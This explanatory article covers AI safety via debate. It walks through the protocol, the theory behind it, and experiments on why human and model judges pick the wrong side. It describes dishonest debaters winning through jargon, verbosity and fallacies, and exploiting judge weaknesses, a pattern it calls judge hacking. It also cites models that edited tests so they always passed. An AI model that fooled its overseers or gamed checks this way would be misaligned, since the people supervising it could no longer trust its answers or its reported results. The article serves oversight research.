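# Judge error in AI safety debate: wrong verdicts, disagreeing experts and proposed remedies

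## How a debate brings a disputed step to a judge

AI safety debate is a proposed method for training and checking AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced it. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The winner receives a reward, and over many debates those rewards should favor honest argument. The judge does not need to be an expert on the question, but must be right about the narrow point on which the two sides end up disagreeing, because a wrong verdict there rewards the wrong debater.

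The need for such a method comes from how developers train language models with human feedback. People mark the better of a model's answers, and training makes similar answers more frequent. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues point out that a person who cannot perform a backflip can still recognise one, but that some answers contain flaws too subtle for the person to see. Researchers call the task of supervising systems on such questions scalable oversight. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, gives the example of a physicist who is paid for each answer according to how good it looks to a layperson. The physicist then has a reason to hand in lazy and incorrect work, and a model that knows more physics than its supervisors would face the same incentive.

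### The protocol, with one example

For example, a tool rental company might use a program to keep its customer accounts. A customer pays a 50-dollar deposit, takes a drill home, and gets the deposit back on returning the drill. Someone asks whether the program can ever return a negative balance. The person asking can read a few lines of the code, but not the whole program.

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. The rules allow them to give the same answer, though experimenters often assign opposite sides. Here the first debater answers that the program never returns a negative balance, and the second answers that it sometimes does. The first debater supports its answer with a trace, a written chain of steps:

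1. The balance starts at zero.
2. Only the deposit routine and the refund routine change it.
3. The deposit routine adds 50 dollars.
4. The refund routine subtracts 50 dollars.
5. The refund routine runs only after a deposit.
6. So every subtraction has an earlier addition to match it, and the balance never falls below zero.

The conclusion follows if the first five steps hold and we read the fifth to mean that each refund follows a separate deposit. But suppose the fifth step is false because a customer who cancels a booking before paying anything also triggers the refund routine, leaving the account at minus 50 dollars. The second debater is then the honest debater, meaning the one defending the correct answer, and the first is the dishonest debater. These labels depend only on which answer is correct, not on what either system believes or intends.

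The debaters now take turns making short statements. The second debater accepts steps one to four and attacks step five by naming the cancellation page. The first debater replies that the page opens only to customers who have paid. The second debater then shows the judge the line of cancellation code that calls the refund routine, with no check above it. When material is too large for the judge to read, debaters may reveal pieces of it, provided the pieces are genuine. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays hidden. The debate has narrowed from a whole program to a few lines of code and one sentence, "the refund routine runs only after a deposit". The judge rules on that sentence, which is the disputed step, and the ruling decides the debate.

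The 2018 rules contain no instruction to narrow the argument in this way. Irving and colleagues expected good play to narrow it, because one exposed flaw is enough to defeat an answer, a debater who switches to a new line of argument concedes the old one, and the exchange stops when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. When Barnes and colleagues tried free-form debates between people, the argument often failed to narrow. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered attention back to the most compelling part of their case. So the team wrote the narrowing into the rules. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims and object to the other side's argument, and each then concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument. One challenged objection becomes the whole topic of the next round. When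 no challenge remains, or the permitted rounds run out, the judge decides the last dispute, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

The debaters' rewards are zero-sum, so one gains what the other loses. In the version that the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes, the amount depends on the judge's confidence: a judge who is 75% sure of one answer gives its debater a small gain and the opponent a small loss. Both debaters can be copies of a single model, which then improves by playing against itself, much as game-playing systems learned chess and Go. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running the debate. Because human judges are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a separate model to predict their verdicts and using it to decide most debates. That model would presumably learn any mistaken habits the human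 judges have.

### What the judge is spared, and what the judge must get right

Debaters can narrow a dispute over repeated rounds, which researchers call recursion, so that the judge has much less to read. The full case for an answer is a tree in which the answer rests on several claims, each of those rests on several more, and so on down to claims that a person can check directly. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count the bottom claims as q^d, with q claims at every split and d levels of splitting. Ten claims per split and three levels give a thousand bottom claims. A judge checking the whole argument would have to settle all of them, but the judge of a debate follows one branch and settles only the claim at its end. For a long computation, Irving and colleagues describe a halving procedure in which one debater states the result at the end and at the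 midpoint, the other points to the half that contains the lie, and they repeat the process on that half. About twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one. The judge never sees the other branches, and trusts them only because an opponent who wanted to win chose this branch as the weakest. That inference fails if the opponent knows that a flaw exists but cannot find it, which is the "obfuscated argument" problem that Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*.

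All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They mean a lie that convinces the judge. In the rental example, the dishonest debater needs an account of the cancellation page that fits every line of code the opponent might show, so the honest debater needs to find only one line that does not fit. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in one setting and fail in another.

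The theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm H, which reads a statement and returns true or false in polynomial time, meaning roughly that its running time grows at a manageable rate with the length of the input. Asking H directly settles only the questions that H can answer alone. If one AI may propose a supporting statement x for H to check, we can also settle any question q for which some x makes H(q, x) true. With an opponent, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so the first debater wins if it has a statement x for which H returns true whatever the opponent's reply y. Each further exchange adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it runs. The proof assumes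 that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that H can be chosen to suit the problem, which isn't possible with a human judge.

Later theory puts realistic limits on the debaters but still idealises the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that, under suitable assumptions, a fixed number of human judgements is enough to check a computation of any polynomial length. In its model, as in that of Li and colleagues, human judgement is an oracle, a black box that returns an answer on request. At the last step of Li and colleagues' protocol, the first debater wins if its claim matches the oracle's answer and loses otherwise. The oracle's answers also define what counts as correct. If a judge in this model sees that the routine is called "refund" and mistakenly concludes that a deposit must have come first,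 the judge accepts step five, which makes step five true within the model. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee no longer applies to the actual rental program.

### False acceptance, false rejection and errors that repeat

A judge who accepts step five commits a false acceptance, endorsing a wrong step and with it a wrong answer. If the company repairs the program so that cancelling no longer triggers a refund, a judge who still rejects step five commits a false rejection. When the judge must choose between two answers, every wrong verdict accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, so the label depends on which answer is up for approval. A judge who may decline to decide can withhold approval from a right answer without accepting a wrong one. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* recommends that the judge stay at 50-50 until one side has made a complete case, even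 if that side has plainly argued better, and that researchers tolerate many unresolved debates so long as the resolved ones are right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound false rejections and false acceptances separately. Completeness c means that an honest debater gets a true claim accepted with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does, so a false rejection has probability at most 1 − c. Soundness s means that no dishonest debater can get a false claim accepted with probability greater than s. They require c to be above one half and s to be below it.

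In a training signal, false acceptance is worse than false rejection. Reward makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent, so a model that wins by defending faulty code will produce more such defences, and nothing in the training data marks the first one as a mistake. A false rejection mostly wastes a good answer, although a judge who always rejected correct answers of a certain kind would train the model to stop giving them. People left without an answer can wait or gather more evidence, while people with a confident wrong answer are likely to act on it. Irving and colleagues write, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Li and colleagues cite models that were trained on software tasks in slightly misconfigured environments and learned to edit the tests so that they always passed. In some cases the models went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

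Repeating a debate can correct a judge's random errors but not systematic ones. If a hasty judge misreads step five one time in five, independently at each reading, the majority verdict of five readings is right about 94% of the time. This is random error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for it. Their oracle may answer at random, provided its answers are independent, and repeating the debate then makes the majority outcome reliable. The judge who trusts the routine's name makes a systematic error, one that occurs predictably on a kind of question, and so gets the step wrong at all five readings.

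In the 2018 paper's one experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a small image classifier to judge which handwritten digit an image showed from six visible pixels. Two game-playing programs saw the whole image, committed to different labels, and took turns revealing pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, even against the best of nine possible lies. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, whereas the successful lies clustered on eights and nines. A liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest side could not prove that a digit was not an 8 by pointing to a gap. When AI systems learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, researchers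 call it judge hacking, a term that appears in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

### Judging without an opponent

To find out whether the opponent helps, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, the judge may ask questions, and nobody argues the other side. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. In the rental case, the judge would see the six-step trace and could ask about cancellations, but would have to think of them first. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) treats consultancy as a simplified version of ordinary training from human feedback. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in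 consultancy.

Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023) introduced the comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using questions about long stories that the judges had not read. With people as debaters and consultants, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. The debate figure came after months of practice, and judges still confidently backed the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of questions, according to *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. With AI systems in the same roles, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, too close to show an advantage for either. The AI debaters of 2023 offered much less useful evidence from the stories than people had, and the AI consultants were poor at defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, consider consultancy a weak baseline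 because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so there is some doubt about how much a win over it proves.

The judge in such experiments is either a person or a language model weaker than the debaters. Michael and colleagues used people, Kenton and colleagues used weaker models, and Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used both. A weaker model is a convenient stand-in for a person because experimenters can vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters, but it may not make the same errors a person would.

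Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that human judgement was the untested part of the scheme and that only experiments with people could test it. They thought debate would amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who follows an argument and drops a bias once a debater exposes it could reach answers far beyond what that judge would find alone. A judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias would end up worse off, because the debaters would learn to supply it. If so, debate may fail below some threshold of judging ability, though Irving and Askell called this only an intuition and allowed that the threshold could vary widely between questions. Testing it requires questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, but the questions for which people most want debate have no known answers. In their own informal trial, experts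 debated a problem in theoretical computer science, and the layperson who was present throughout picked the liar. That person had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who could not see what the judge was thinking, never corrected the misunderstanding.

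## What makes human judges choose the wrong side

A judge can choose the wrong side by misunderstanding the question, as the layperson in Irving and Askell's trial did. Later experiments point to four broader causes: judges overlook an argument or stop the debate too soon, they respond to how a debater presents a case, they may favor whichever side speaks first, and they arrive with beliefs that the debate fails to correct. Presentation matters more for training than speaking order does, because a debater fully controls its own style and can learn what works, whereas a coin toss can decide who speaks first.

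### Judges who miss the deciding argument

Early experiments gave little reason to think that debate would help people. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard reading comprehension questions. A year later, Michael and colleagues got the 84% accuracy mentioned above, also on hard reading comprehension questions. In their protocol, the judge could question the debaters and chose when to end the debate.

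The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* could not read the story under discussion, a science fiction piece of about 28,000 characters. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. By the end of a typical debate, the judge had seen about 3.5% of the story. In 91% of the sessions, judges started with a probability between 45% and 55% for either answer, so their mistakes must come mostly from the debate itself rather than from prior belief.

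Michael and colleagues hand-tagged each wrongly judged debate with the factors that contributed to the error. A debate could have several tags. In 38% of these debates, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round. In another 8%, the judge ended it immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the new reasoning. The judge misread the question in 17%. Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge in only 8%, although 13% were tagged separately because the judge based the decision on superficial features of the debaters' behavior.

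Judges were 84% accurate across 154 debates, so these percentages describe only about 24 wrong verdicts. The 25% for stopping too early is six debates, and the 8% for rhetoric is two. These counts show that the mistakes occur, but they are too small to rank the mistakes with any confidence.

Judges can choose the wrong side by stopping too early. In the drill-rental example, a judge who stopped after the opening round would have read a tidy six-step trace and one objection, but not the line of cancellation code that decides the matter. The scoring rule gave judges some reason to hurry. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. Another round was therefore worth taking if the judge expected it to supply more than 0.05 bits of information, one bit being enough to settle a fair coin toss.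 The average round supplied 0.09 bits, so judges who stopped after one round probably lowered their expected score, though an average over all rounds may not hold for a particular debate. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait one more round after the first round and after any change of mind.

Debaters also contribute to wrong verdicts. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had left important evidence unused, and in 21% the debaters had failed to engage with each other's arguments. Still, judges' accuracy varied a good deal even with the same pool of debaters. The two best judges made no mistakes in their combined 36 debates, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Judges were also overconfident when they felt most certain. When they put at least 95% on an answer, they were right 88% of the time.

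### Judges who respond to presentation

The debaters in that experiment argued however they chose, so the two errors from rhetoric do not show what a deliberate effort to sway judges would achieve. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested such an effort on behalf of both the true and the false side.

Liu and colleagues started from four short detective stories with known solutions. In each, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had been most inclined to think guilty. In *The Diamond Necklace*, for instance, a necklace vanishes from a bed during a cocktail party. The culprit, Fiona Duncan, wears pointed heels of a kind that leaves deep marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect, Colonel Barrow, wears a baggy suit with very large pockets. Both debaters had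 the same facts and were told not to invent any. Each recounted the case, then argued for its accusation, then rebutted the other side, for six turns in total. The judges, whom the paper calls adjudicators, read the debate but not the story.

For each story, the team produced one plain debate and sixteen manipulated ones, making 68 debates across all the stories. To create the manipulated debates, they applied four manipulations to each side and wrote two variants of every combination. They changed only the manipulated side's argument and rebuttal, and kept the opening turns and everything the other side wrote the same.

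Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and excluded 31 for failing a simple check on the story or reading implausibly fast, leaving 369. Each person judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they named the culprit. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how far each manipulation moved verdicts toward the side that used it.

| Manipulation | What the debater does | Shift (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
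|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps tying later arguments back to the facts in its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | Relies on one faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Uses legal or forensic terms that add no content | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Spends more words, and one extra supporting reason, on the same case | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
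| All four pooled | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled shift is statistically significant (p = .002), but none of the four individual shifts is. Only about 75 judges saw each manipulation, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. All four estimates are in the same direction, and a test for differences among them found no significant difference (p = .956). The experiment therefore supports the claim that such manipulations work, but does not show that long speeches work better than jargon. The estimate for verbosity is also hard to interpret, because the longer speeches added a reason as well as words, and a judge may properly give weight to a reason.

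When the first speaker used a manipulation, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker. When the second speaker used one, 49.7% chose the first speaker. The reported shift of 8.6 points is half of this 17.2-point gap. In plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a manipulation. All of the visible movement therefore came from debates in which the second speaker used one. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so noise could easily hide a modest benefit for first speakers. But it is also possible that these tactics mainly help a side that is behind.

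The manipulations were applied equally to true and false accusations, so there was no reason to expect them to lower accuracy on average. But they distort the training reward, because a model that won debates by padding its speeches would learn to pad them whether or not its answer was correct. The honest debater would then have to do the same to keep up.

The experiment shows that people are susceptible to manipulative tactics, but it cannot show how often debaters would come up with effective ones unprompted. Liu and colleagues told the debaters which tactics to use. They also tested each manipulated debate on six language models before showing it to people, and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the manipulated side and none changed away from it. They regenerated the debates that failed this test.

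The other limitation is that the opponent never saw the manipulated speech. Its turns stayed fixed, so its rebuttal answered a prepared summary of the manipulated side's claim. In a real debate, the opponent could tell the judge that the forensic vocabulary was empty or that a third explanation existed. Here it could dispute the accusation but couldn't point out the tactic, so judges had less protection than debate is supposed to give them.

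### Whether noticing the tactic helps

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the debate, defined in the questionnaire as features of style or reasoning that might sway a judge. About 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 88 of the 297 judges of manipulated debates (30%) correctly identified the more biased side, and 11% also identified the type of bias.

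The 88 judges who identified the manipulated side had chosen it less often than the others, 48% against 63%. Recognising a tactic may help a judge discount it. But the judges were asked about bias after giving their verdicts, and a judge who has just rejected a side may be more inclined to call it biased. These judges were no better at finding the culprit: 52% of them were right, compared with 51% of the rest. That is roughly what one should expect, because the manipulated side was the honest one half of the time, so a judge who marks down every padded speech will also mark down correct ones.

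Liu and colleagues also found no reliable link between better verdicts and judges' reported experience of judging or taking part in debates, or their familiarity with detective puzzles or the specific bias. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them little, but with so many comparisons this difference may well be due to chance. Judges who gave either of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

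The type of evidence judges relied on seemed at first to be a more promising explanation for their errors. Two researchers sorted 242 participants' usable written explanations of their verdicts by the main evidence they relied on. Of the judges who relied on physical evidence, 77% were right (43 of 56), compared with 46% of the rest (86 of 186). Judges who relied on a suspect's opportunity or suspicious behavior did particularly badly.

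The overall advantage of relying on physical evidence comes mostly from one story, *The Diamond Necklace*, whose solution depended on a physical clue. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. This makes sense because the marks in the carpet gave the culprit away, while the colonel's pockets suggested only that he could have hidden something. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, the other story in which judges often cited physical evidence, those who did so were right less often than the rest (63% against 76%). Hardly anyone cited it in the remaining two stories. Focusing on physical evidence did not protect judges from the manipulations either. In manipulated debates, 69% of those who relied on it sided with the manipulated debater.

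### Judges who favor the first speaker

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues conclude that judges substantially prefer the first speaker, and say that their balanced design rules out other explanations.

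However, the side accusing the culprit spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so comparing 63% with 41% also compares two different pairs of stories. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the true accusation came first, and 51% and 29% in the two where it came second. The difference could come from the speaking order, the difficulty of the stories or both.

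A little evidence suggests that the difficulty of the stories doesn't explain the whole gap. The six language models that screened the debates also judged the plain versions. They gave 5 correct verdicts out of 12 where the true side opened and 8 out of 12 where it spoke second, so the stories that people found harder were not harder for the models. However, the sample is small, and the models are a different kind of judge. Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of order from that of difficulty. Until then, the 22-point gap is best treated as an upper guess at the effect of speaking order.

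If the preference is real, it is less worrying for training than a preference for jargon. When a coin toss decides who opens, honest and dishonest debaters get the advantage equally often, and neither can learn to obtain it. The preference still weakens the reward for honesty, because many verdicts depend on the toss. Repeating a debate in the same order would also repeat the error.

### Judges who already have an opinion

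People asked to judge a debate on vaccines or masks usually already have a view, unlike the judges in Michael and colleagues' study, who had none about the fictional stories they ruled on. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 for this reason in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. From a pool of 650 people, they selected 34 with mainstream views on the disease and 34 with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 specific claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Even a person with broadly correct beliefs can misjudge a claim like this, since someone convinced that masks work may be too quick to reject it.

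Participants first gave a verdict and a confidence rating on their own. They then had three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, could ask questions in each round, and gave a final verdict. The debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and had access to reference sources. As in earlier experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time. After removing low-quality sessions, Rahman and colleagues had 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.

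Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views gained 6.9 points with debate and lost 7.5 with consultancy. Sceptical judges gained 7.0 points with debate and 5.0 with consultancy, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. The direct test of whether debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptical ones was not significant either (p = 0.13).

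The clearest benefit of debate was that fewer judges abandoned a correct answer. Mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 8.6% of all debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of all consultancy sessions. Among sessions in which the judge started out right, the rates were about 13% and 36%. The harm from consultancy was concentrated in sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In those sessions, mainstream judges who had started out right gave up the right answer in six cases out of ten, and sceptical judges did so in about four out of ten.

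Judges' general views about the disease made little difference to their accuracy. Sceptics and mainstream judges were only two points apart before the debates and finished at 69.0% and 71.1%. How sure a judge was of the particular claim seems to have mattered more. Of the judges who began a debate wrong but with low confidence, 62% changed to the right answer, compared with 33% of those who began wrong and strongly confident. In consultancy the figures were 54% and 42%. These differences between the two formats could easily be due to chance, and Rahman and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But two out of three confidently wrong judges in the debates kept their view after three rounds of argument against it, which suggests that debate protects correct beliefs better than it corrects wrong ones.

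A judge can also acquire a prior belief from the AI system itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. In their main experiment, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their estimate again. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

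GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants were right on 74% without the list and 73% with it, so on average, 20 minutes of research per question left them no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. The research raised their confidence in those answers, even the wrong ones. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants were not simply endorsing whatever they read, but when GPT-4 was wrong, their research more often supported the mistake than exposed it.

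The participants' own accounts show that many treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One person who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". That inference would be reasonable after a thorough search by someone who knew where to look, but these participants were amateurs reading about hearsay rules and surgical complications. The lists were of limited use to them, since experts thought only 39% of the suggested points for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

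An extended version of Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), under the same title, also describes ten people who answered the same questions with web searches and no AI advice. They averaged 73%, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the result would fit the idea that advice from a fairly reliable model brings both good and bad researchers closer to the model's own accuracy.

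None of those participants heard the other side, but in an earlier experiment in the extended version, half the participants did. In that experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an older model, and half of them first read one argument for each of the two answers. This is a single-turn debate without rebuttals. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without, both slightly below the model's own 75%. It did make people defer less to the model. Talking to the model would have moved someone who started at 50% to about 83% in favor of its preferred answer, but only to about 74% if they had read both arguments. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often (p < .001). Oversight exists for these cases, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison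 in advance, so it needs repeating.

### How much protection an opponent gives

Judges were about ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both in Michael and colleagues' study with human debaters and on COVID-19. The hand-tagged errors suggest that debate helps because an opponent brings up missing evidence without waiting for the judge to ask the right question. In 52% of the wrongly judged consultancies, Michael and colleagues found that the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

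Debate's apparent advantage over consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. A judge who always believes a consultant that is wrong half of the time will score 50%. The judges of Rahman and colleagues were already right 61% of the time before they met the consultant, so trusting it could only lower their accuracy. People's use of AI systems is closer to consulting a model that picks its own answer, and a judge who always believes such a model will score 75% if the model is right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with advice from a frontier model of that kind. However, an average over all questions may understate debate's benefit if it helps only on the minority of questions that the model gets wrong. Debate's advantage over consultancy may also grow with more capable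 models, since Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

The detective debates do not contradict any of this, because Liu and colleagues had no consultancy condition. Their experiment cannot show whether judges would have been more or less easily swayed without an opponent. It does show that a written reply from an opponent is not enough to cancel the effect of presentation. The truth also had almost no advantage in these debates. The reported accuracies imply that about 52% of all judges picked the culprit, barely better than chance. The judges could not question the debaters, judged a single case after one practice round, and faced an innocent suspect chosen for looking guilty.

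In the model that Liu and colleagues fitted, a manipulation multiplies the odds that a judge chooses the side using it by about 1.44. Judges in the better debates run by Michael and colleagues were 84% accurate, which is odds of 5.25 to 1 in favor of the honest debater. If only the dishonest debater used such tactics, and they worked equally well on those judges, then by a rough estimate the odds would fall to 3.6 to 1 and accuracy to 78%, a noticeable loss but still better than consultancy. Practised judges might resist more, and opponents who could reply to the tactics would presumably help them. But the tactics came from a prompt and were the same for every judge, so a debater that adapted them to each judge could well do more damage.

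## When the judge is a weaker language model

Many debate experiments use a language model as the judge because that makes large numbers of verdicts affordable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues) tested debate and its alternatives on nine sets of questions with four judges, which took about five million model calls. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) puts the cost of one debate about a programming problem at roughly six cents. Training needs far more verdicts than research does, so a model would probably judge most debates during training too, as Irving and colleagues suggested.

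Model judges avoid some human errors. For example, they cannot reach a wrong verdict by stopping a debate early, because these experiments fix the number of rounds in advance. But a model judge often sees the deciding argument and still reasons wrongly about it. It may also describe a check that it never performed and give the result a high confidence rating.

### Flaws that the judge was told about

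Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, for both debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. On some questions, only the debaters could read the source article. On others, such as logic and mathematics, the judge had the same information as the debaters and could in principle work out the answer alone.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks. Most judges were also more accurate with debate than alone when the debate gave them information from an article they couldn't read. When nothing was hidden from the judges, the two middling ones gained little or nothing from debate, and both the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with it than alone.

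To find out why, the team read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were logic exercises in which the judge had to decide whether a statement followed from simple stipulated facts, such as "Fae is a cat". The judge made a logical error in 11 of these, and the honest debater argued badly in the other. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The main experiments used the same model for debaters and judge, so a model that could find the flaw as a debater apparently failed to take it into account as a judge.

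Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models because developers fine-tune them mostly to answer questions. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. The researchers guess that a weak judge's own reasoning displaces the better reasoning the debaters supplied.

The other twelve debates concerned questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and their causes of error were more varied. Six questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient interpretation. In two debates, the judge was inattentive and let the dishonest debater steer it toward only part of the question. Two more failed because the honest debater argued poorly, one because the judge reasoned badly, and one because settling the question required outside information. Twenty-four transcripts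 are too few to establish how common each error is, but the logic exercises show that a debate can raise the right objection and still end in the wrong verdict.

The same experiments also tested AIs that chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent present, judges rejected wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones somewhat less often. This is probably a good trade in training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

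### Adding a critic that may agree

In the debates of Elasky and colleagues, no debater has to defend an assigned side. One model, the proposer, writes an answer to a problem and argues for it. A second copy of the same model acts as critic and declares whether it agrees with the answer. They then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model labels the answer correct or incorrect. The comparison condition has no critic, and it is a fairer form of consultancy than usual because the proposer defends its own answer.

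The judge sees the whole problem and the whole answer. The team used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A programming answer counts as correct if the program passes a set of hidden tests. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

Elasky and colleagues measured judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", we count the answers that deserve the label and receive it (TP), those that receive it wrongly (FP), and those that deserve it but don't receive it (FN). Then

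F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 75 out of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 75%. Its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", since it never catches a wrong answer, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

The table gives results for five pairs of models, from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Opus) and OpenAI (gpt-oss). False acceptances are given as a share of all answers judged. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

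| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | False acceptances, consultancy → debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
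| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges and made no detectable difference to the other two, where the data are consistent with a gain of a few points at most. For the first three, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while false rejections changed by less than two. But the judges still accepted many wrong answers. About a quarter of the answers in the first row were wrong, so the judge accepted roughly 60% of the wrong ones with consultancy and a third with debate. By the same rough estimate, Opus 4.5 accepted about 70% of wrong answers with consultancy and just under half with debate.

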